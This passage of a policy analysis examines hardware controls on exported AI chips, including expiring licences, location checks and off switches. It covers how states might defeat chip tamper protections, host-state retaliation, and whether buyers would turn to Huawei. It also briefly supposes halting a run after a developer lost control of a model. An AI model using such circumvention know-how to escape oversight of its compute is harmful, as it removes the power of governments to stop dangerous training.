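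A host state also has resources that a smuggler doesn't. It can send the local police to guard the building instead of having to hide from them. It can borrow or spend billions of dollars, hire specialists openly and keep them at work for years. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* gives a small example of how official tolerance can help. A company with a restricted Blackwell server at a Shanghai data centre borrowed 90 million yuan (about $13 million) from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency, and described the server in its loan documents. The borrower evidently felt little need to hide the machine from a state-owned lender, though this doesn't show that Beijing organised the smuggling.

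On the other hand, a state has more to lose. If Nvidia stopped selling to the UAE, the country couldn't start buying again under a new name, as the people behind a shell company can.

### How hard the chips would be to unlock

A host state that controlled the building could examine the chips for as long as it liked. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and money to defeat its protections, and tamper-resistant if some do. The same chip could therefore be tamper-proof against smugglers but only tamper-resistant against a state.

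Ansari accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could defeat the protections on individual chips, but considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to do this to thousands of them. Petrie argued more cautiously that physical attacks on his 2024 firmware design might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

Petrie's 2025 design has stronger protections, but it is still meant mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion to spend. He describes a state that openly tries to unlock the chips as a more ambitious case. To unlock 100,000 chips, the secret project could spend $10,000 on each, around a quarter of the price of an H200 with its share of a server. A state that owned a $30 billion cluster might well pay that. Whether unlocking so many chips is economically implausible depends on the cost per chip,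 which nobody has reliably measured because engineers haven't extensively tested these protections on high-performance AI chips.

Existing security hardware is only a rough guide to how well AI chips could resist tampering by a state. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers broke an older IBM device, and it isn't clear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. Designers would also have to adapt the devices' enclosures to AI chips, which give off much more heat. Petrie and colleagues want their own mechanism to resist states eventually, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

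Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They expect on-chip mechanisms to have unfixable design flaws that let owners bypass the controls, unless governments make a major effort that could include replacing millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their view carries extra weight because Kulp also led RAND's report on expiring licences.

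Much of the disagreement is about whether an attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. In the Abu Dhabi example, 3,333 licences run out each day, so engineers would have to unlock chips at that rate to keep the whole cluster running. If they unlocked 100 a day, they would have 3,000 working chips after a month, far too few to continue the original run at a useful speed. But a flaw in the shared design, or help from an insider at the chipmaker, might let one solution work on every chip. A state could offer the insider a great deal of money or protection.

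Ansari considers it more dangerous for a state to tamper with chips during design or manufacture, because this could affect a whole production run. The UAE doesn't make Nvidia's chips, so it would need help from someone who does.

Ansari recommends protections that leave evidence of tampering, so that inspectors could discover a violation even if they couldn't prevent it. Petrie and Aarne also think tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide. This would help with a host that wanted to appear cooperative, because discovery would embarrass it, but a government that had already seized the site would have much less to hide.

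### Retaliation afterwards

Even a successful halt could hurt the United States if the host punished American companies. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, and within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers in several countries began running short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order on 19 November.

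The UAE has less industrial leverage than China, but it has retaliated against a friendly country over a smaller matter. In 2010, after Canada refused to give Emirati airlines more landing rights, the UAE made Canadian forces leave Camp Mirage, a base they used to supply troops in Afghanistan. No halt has happened yet, so how the UAE would respond to one is conjecture. It could put similar pressure on the United States, which has forces at Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi, or cancel some of the investment it has promised in American data centres. It could also press its case through MGX, an Emirati investment company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun that owns part of OpenAI.

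The UAE would have good reasons not to seize the site. Iran attacked it this year, and it depends on the United States for much of its air defence. Its planned campus also needs years of further chip deliveries. It would probably delay instead, which would still give the training run time to finish if Washington could check where the chips were but not disable them.

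## Whether buyers would turn to other suppliers

A government worried about a halt order could also protect itself well in advance by buying chips that Washington cannot stop. Opponents of chip controls often warn of this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that security and privacy concerns, together with some loss of performance, could make American chips less appealing and lead countries to buy from other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Nvidia's warning about trust is based on the same expectation.

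Some buyers who believe Washington can stop their chips may pay more or accept worse performance to avoid that risk. Each sale lost this way would leave fewer chips abroad that a halt order could reach, and would weaken the threat to withhold the next shipment. Buyers would switch on a large scale only if a supplier outside American control could make enough chips that were good enough, and if buyers could afford to move their software and believed the other supplier was safer.

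### What a buyer would pay to avoid a shutdown

A buyer that cared only about expected cost would choose the alternative when:

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

Here p₁ is the chance that the US government stops the American chips during their useful life, and p₂ is the chance that the other supplier or its government does the same to its chips. L is the buyer's loss from a shutdown, and C is the extra cost of the alternative, including slower work, more electricity and rewritten software.

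Suppose a shutdown would destroy the whole value of a $30 billion cluster, and the buyer puts the chance of one at 5 percent with American chips and 1 percent with another supplier's. Avoiding American chips is then worth $1.2 billion, or 4 percent of the price. If the alternative cost $10 billion more, the two probabilities would have to differ by more than 33 percentage points to justify switching. A ministry might instead have a $500 million cluster that runs tax collection and hospital records, where a shutdown would do $5 billion of damage. With the same 5 and 1 percent probabilities, it should be willing to pay $200 million extra, or 40 percent of the price. So governments with small, sensitive systems would probably leave first, and the owners of giant training clusters, the targets of a halt order, would leave last.

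An off switch would raise p₁ directly, while a location report hardly changes it because the chips keep running whatever the report contains. The report has other drawbacks, such as the risk of data theft, and a buyer who fails the check might lose future deliveries. A reseller planning to ship its chips to Shenzhen would have a strong reason to avoid chips with location checks, but the checks are meant to deter such buyers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies its warning to both location checks and kill switches, but it doesn't name a buyer who has switched suppliers because of either.

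### Huawei's output

The most plausible alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, writes in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article opposing the attachment of chip controls to the defence bill, that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI) in the first half of 2026. The number comes from a report by the market research firm IDC that covers shipments inside China only (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Reuters). Huawei had 28 percent of that market and Nvidia had 34 percent, with 678,000 chips. The figure is good evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia in China, where the government restricts Nvidia's imports and Washington restricts its exports, but it doesn't measure demand in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur.

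Huawei's growth has been fast, though. In July 2025 a senior Trump administration official said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2025). The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025. Part of the gap may exist because the official's number left out a stockpile of 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. Either way, the claim in CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that Huawei can produce only 200,000 AI chips a year is badly out of date.

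Demand in China has grown just as quickly. Huawei aims to make roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips this year, and Tom's Hardware expects that to fall short of demand. In September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, ruled out a full international expansion because "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei does send limited volumes to a few countries where demand is especially strong, but Xu didn't name them.

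DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates that all Chinese vendors together will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13 percent of the world total. That implies a world market of around 16 million, of which perhaps 11 or 12 million go to customers outside China. If Chinese vendors exported 100,000 chips, they would have roughly 1 percent of the market outside their own country. (IDC and DIGITIMES count chips differently, so this is only a rough guide.)

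Nvidia's share of particular regions is harder to determine, because its accounts sort revenue by where customers are billed or headquartered, and the chips often run elsewhere. Its position in the Gulf looks very strong. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October the Saudi company Humain agreed with Nvidia on capacity for about 27,000 more GPUs, although the later and larger part still needs final agreements. In Europe, the Jülich supercomputer JUPITER uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips, while LUMI in Finland uses AMD chips.

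Buyers who switched from Nvidia to AMD, Google, Amazon or Cerebras would still be relying on an American company, which the US government can regulate. South Korean firms such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI mostly design chips for running finished models rather than training new ones. Their manufacturers also use American equipment, which gives the US government a way to restrict these firms too.

### Performance, software and tenants

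Tom's Hardware compares the Ascend chips with Nvidia's, but some of its Nvidia figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros. Training mostly doesn't benefit from sparsity, so the table below halves those figures. FP8 is a compact number format that developers increasingly use for training, and a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

| Chip | Year | FP8 petaflops | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
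|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | About 2 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | About 5 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 | 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | Planned for 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H200 from 2023, which is as fast as an H100. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have the computing power of about two million H100s, although the site will use a smaller number of newer Nvidia chips. Matching that would take about four million Ascend 950DTs, which is nearly two years of production by all Chinese vendors combined.

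Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The company told reporters in September that clusters of around 100,000 chips had become standard for training some of the largest models, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, a French version of a Reuters report. Xu expected many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027. Larger clusters use more electricity, which would put off most foreign buyers, though perhaps not as much in the Gulf, where power is cheap.

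Software also makes switching harder. Most AI code runs on CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia has developed since 2007, and Huawei has its own equivalent. Common tools hide many of the differences from the programmer, but engineers at a frontier developer write a lot of low-level code for one kind of chip and would have to rewrite and retest it. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), citing The Register, reports Huawei's claim that the industry's reliance on CUDA is easing. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim has some truth for customers who only run finished models. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could tune it for Ascend chips. V4's weights are public, so a ministry that wants a chatbot can run the model on those chips without doing the tuning itself.

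Many buyers would also lose their tenants if they switched suppliers. Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's new agreement, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, and OpenAI is to train its models at Stargate UAE. Neither would want to use Huawei chips. American officials warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere might violate US export rules, because they suspected that Huawei had made it with restricted American technology. A Gulf company that switched to escape American pressure would lose the customers who justified building on that scale.

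### Whether Huawei would be safer

A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Huawei trades the risk of interference by Washington for the risk of interference by Beijing. China cut off Nexperia's exports within days of the Dutch order in 2025, so a buyer can't assume Beijing would never use a supplier as leverage. Several Western governments excluded Huawei from their mobile networks partly because they feared Chinese officials could make the company interfere with those networks. A country on bad terms with Washington and good terms with Beijing might still reasonably prefer Huawei. For most European governments, p₂ is probably at least as high as p₁, in which case no price difference would justify the switch.

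Renting Chinese chips leaves a foreign customer more exposed to a cutoff than buying them. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes a 1-billion-yuan ($150 million) cluster in the southern Chinese city of Shantou, next to the landing point of undersea cables. Foreign users send their data there and get the model's output back. This gets around Huawei's shortage of chips for export, and Washington can't disable the machines remotely. But the operator in Shantou can end a foreign customer's access in seconds, without having to build an expiring licence into the chips.

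### What buyers have said and done

Malaysia is the closest thing to a test case. Its government plans to spend 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million) on a "sovereign" AI cloud, and in September people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* notes that this would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. The report doesn't mention tracking or remote shutdown, and one source said Malaysia regarded the choice as purely commercial.

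Malaysia's government says it also wants its own cloud to keep classified and personal data from being exposed to foreign laws. That worry is about who can read the data, and it could apply even to chips that nobody can track or switch off. Two months later, the United States offered $50 million for the same project. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that American companies may take part, but Malaysia decides what to buy, and the system stays under Malaysian law and control. The announcement didn't settle which chips the system will use.

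A full switch to Huawei would barely reduce American leverage over frontier training, since the project's whole budget is about a sixtieth of what Stargate UAE will cost. It would matter more as an example to other buyers. Huawei is also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration has been working on a rival offer.

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia seemed open to buying Huawei's Ascend chips, and one person described talks with its data and AI authority as advanced. But the Saudi company Humain has since expanded its business with Nvidia. The National points out that both Saudi Arabia and the UAE depend on American export approvals. Riyadh evidently accepts that dependence for now, or may have approached Huawei partly to get better terms.

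None of these buyers has publicly said that fear of tracking or an off switch influenced a purchase. Such fears may still have influenced some of them privately, and Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is too new to have changed many orders.

### ITAR-free satellites

Tiahrt cites an older case, in which American rules did help foreign competitors. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, crashed just after launch. Engineers from the manufacturer, Loral, took part in the investigation, and a congressional inquiry later concluded that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. In 1998 Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of military goods, which the State Department controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). From March 1999, an American manufacturer needed the department's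 permission to sell a satellite abroad and often to discuss technical details with the customer or its insurer. European-built satellites with controlled American parts needed permission too.

The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, which later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with a satellite it advertised as "ITAR-free". Customers could launch it on cheap Chinese rockets without US approval. Chinese operators bought several, and Indonesia's Indosat launched one in 2009, and the European operator Eutelsat launched another in 2011. Alcatel's share of the market grew from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004.

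American manufacturers lost a lot of market share over the same years, though the size of the loss depends on the measure. The Aerospace Industries Association, their trade group, put the American share of satellite exports at 73 percent in 1995 and 25 percent in 2005. Another widely quoted series shows the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing falling from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. The association estimated that its members lost about $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009.

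The rules probably didn't cause all of this. The first series starts four years before they took effect. Demand for satellites collapsed when the telecoms boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers had been improving with help from their governments. Operators also typically order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites a year, so a few contracts can change the shares a lot. In a later Commerce Department survey, space companies attributed between $1 billion and $2 billion of lost sales from 2009 to 2012 to export controls. That is at most $500 million a year, about a quarter of the association's yearly figure. The survey covers a later period and relies on companies' own guesses, but it suggests that the rules did real damage and that the association's total is too high.

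Congress accepted enough of the industry's case to let the government loosen the rules, and the government took most communications satellites off the military list in 2014. By then Thales Alenia had stopped offering its ITAR-free satellite. The State Department had found in 2013 that Aeroflex, an American supplier, had wrongly sold controlled electronics as if they needed no export permission, and some had gone into satellites sold as ITAR-free. A foreign alternative can therefore contain controlled American parts, and remain subject to US export rules, for years without its buyers knowing.

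The satellite case only partly supports the argument that buyers would switch suppliers. Buyers avoided American satellites because of delays, uncertainty and a ban on Chinese launches, not because they feared Washington would switch off a satellite in orbit. Location verification could therefore drive away chip customers if it came with enough paperwork, even if the check itself were harmless. But satellite buyers could get a product of similar quality from France, while no supplier yet offers chip buyers a comparable alternative.

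### The F-35

For about a week in March 2025, the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Politicians in European countries that had bought the American F-35 fighter began to ask whether Washington could disable their aircraft. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour, though he gave no proof and added that there were simpler ways to ground the planes.

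The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 denied that the jet had a kill switch. Belgium's defence chief said the jet was not remote-controlled, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the claim. Nobody has publicly shown that a switch exists.

European air forces do depend on the United States in other ways. The F-35 needs mission data files, which help it recognise enemy radars, and most partners get theirs from a laboratory at an American air base in Florida. The aircraft also uses American logistics software and a shared international pool of spare parts. If Washington withheld all of these, F-35s could still take off, but they would become less effective and harder to keep flying over the following weeks and months.

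Some purchases were affected, but it is hard to separate the effect of the kill switch from that of the other American policies that Europeans and Canadians disliked that year. Portugal's defence minister said the country had to consider American unpredictability when it replaced its F-16s, but Portugal hadn't ordered F-35s. Canada reviewed its plan to buy 88 F-35s during a trade war in which President Trump repeatedly suggested annexing the country. Spain, which had promised to spend most of its new defence money in Europe, dropped the F-35 in August in favour of European aircraft.

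Other governments announced plans in 2025 to buy more F-35s, with Britain adding 12, Belgium 11 and Denmark 16. The Danish decision is the most telling, because Trump was demanding Greenland at the time and the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee had said he regretted choosing the aircraft. By the end of the year no country had cancelled a signed F-35 contract over a suspected kill switch. Switzerland decided to buy fewer planes than planned because the price had gone up.

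Existing owners had trained pilots, built hangars and planned around the F-35, and Europe has no fighter of its own that is equally hard to detect. Sweden's Gripen even uses an American engine. C in the formula was therefore very large, and most of the buyers who decided against the F-35 were those who had committed the least. Owners of Nvidia chips are in a similar position, but they replace their chips every few years, while air forces keep fighters for decades. Chip buyers would therefore have more chances to switch suppliers if Huawei caught up.

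### Verified location as a way to sell more

Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect it to increase exports. CAIS Action Fund says BIS can either restrict sales broadly, which hinders smugglers but pushes honest buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and lose track of many of the chips. If honest buyers could prove where their chips were, BIS could approve their orders and concentrate on the rest.

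This argument deserves more weight than opponents usually give it, because the largest obstacle for many foreign buyers is getting an American licence at all. A company in Malaysia that can't import Blackwell chips loses much more than one whose chips must answer an hourly ping. The Gulf approvals of November 2025 fit this pattern, since they came with security and reporting conditions.

However, the conditions in those deals went well beyond location, and the recent record is mixed. Fleet Intelligence had been available for six months when Commerce imposed its new licence requirement on Southeast Asia and Brazil, so having a tracking tool didn't keep those markets open. One of the department's main worries there was Chinese customers renting chips, which a location check can't detect. Verification makes a generous export policy safer, but even if the Act passed, Commerce would still decide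 each application case by case and could choose a stricter policy.

The same reasoning could apply to an off switch, which supporters of the Act don't propose. If Washington could stop a chip after delivery, it would risk less by selling it, and might approve sales to countries it now refuses. Buyers who would otherwise get no advanced chips have little to lose by accepting a licence that expires, but those who can already get the same chips without such a licence, such as companies in Germany, would take on a new risk and gain nothing. An off switch might therefore increase sales to the countries Washington trusts least, but lose it some goodwill among its allies.

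### Having the power and using it

European worries about the F-35 show how an action in one place can change beliefs about an unrelated product. Buyers raised their estimates of p₁ because Washington suspended help to Ukraine, even though it had done nothing to any F-35. The first halt order enforced through chips would affect those estimates far more than any bill or technical paper.

A case involving Microsoft suggests that some customers will leave a supplier they think might cut them off. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had ever cut off its services to the court. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.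 The disputed incident apparently led to the switch. But the court could get a workable substitute for word processing and email cheaply and soon, which a buyer of a training cluster could not.

Buyers' reactions would depend largely on why Washington gave the order. If it stopped a run because the developer had lost control of the model, and other governments agreed that the danger was real, a bank in Singapore would have little reason to expect the same treatment. If it stopped a cluster during a quarrel over tariffs, every owner in a country that trades with the United States would have to raise p₁. A promise to use the switch only in emergencies would reassure buyers somewhat, but they would have to trust later presidents to keep it.

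Even frightened buyers couldn't switch suppliers quickly, because Huawei has few chips to sell them. They would still have their American chips, which would still need licences. The loss of leverage would come mostly when they replaced those chips several years later, and would depend on how good the alternatives were by then. A government might well accept that loss to stop a training run it believed was dangerous. The loss would be much harder to justify over a minor dispute, or for a halt that the owner could undo in a week.
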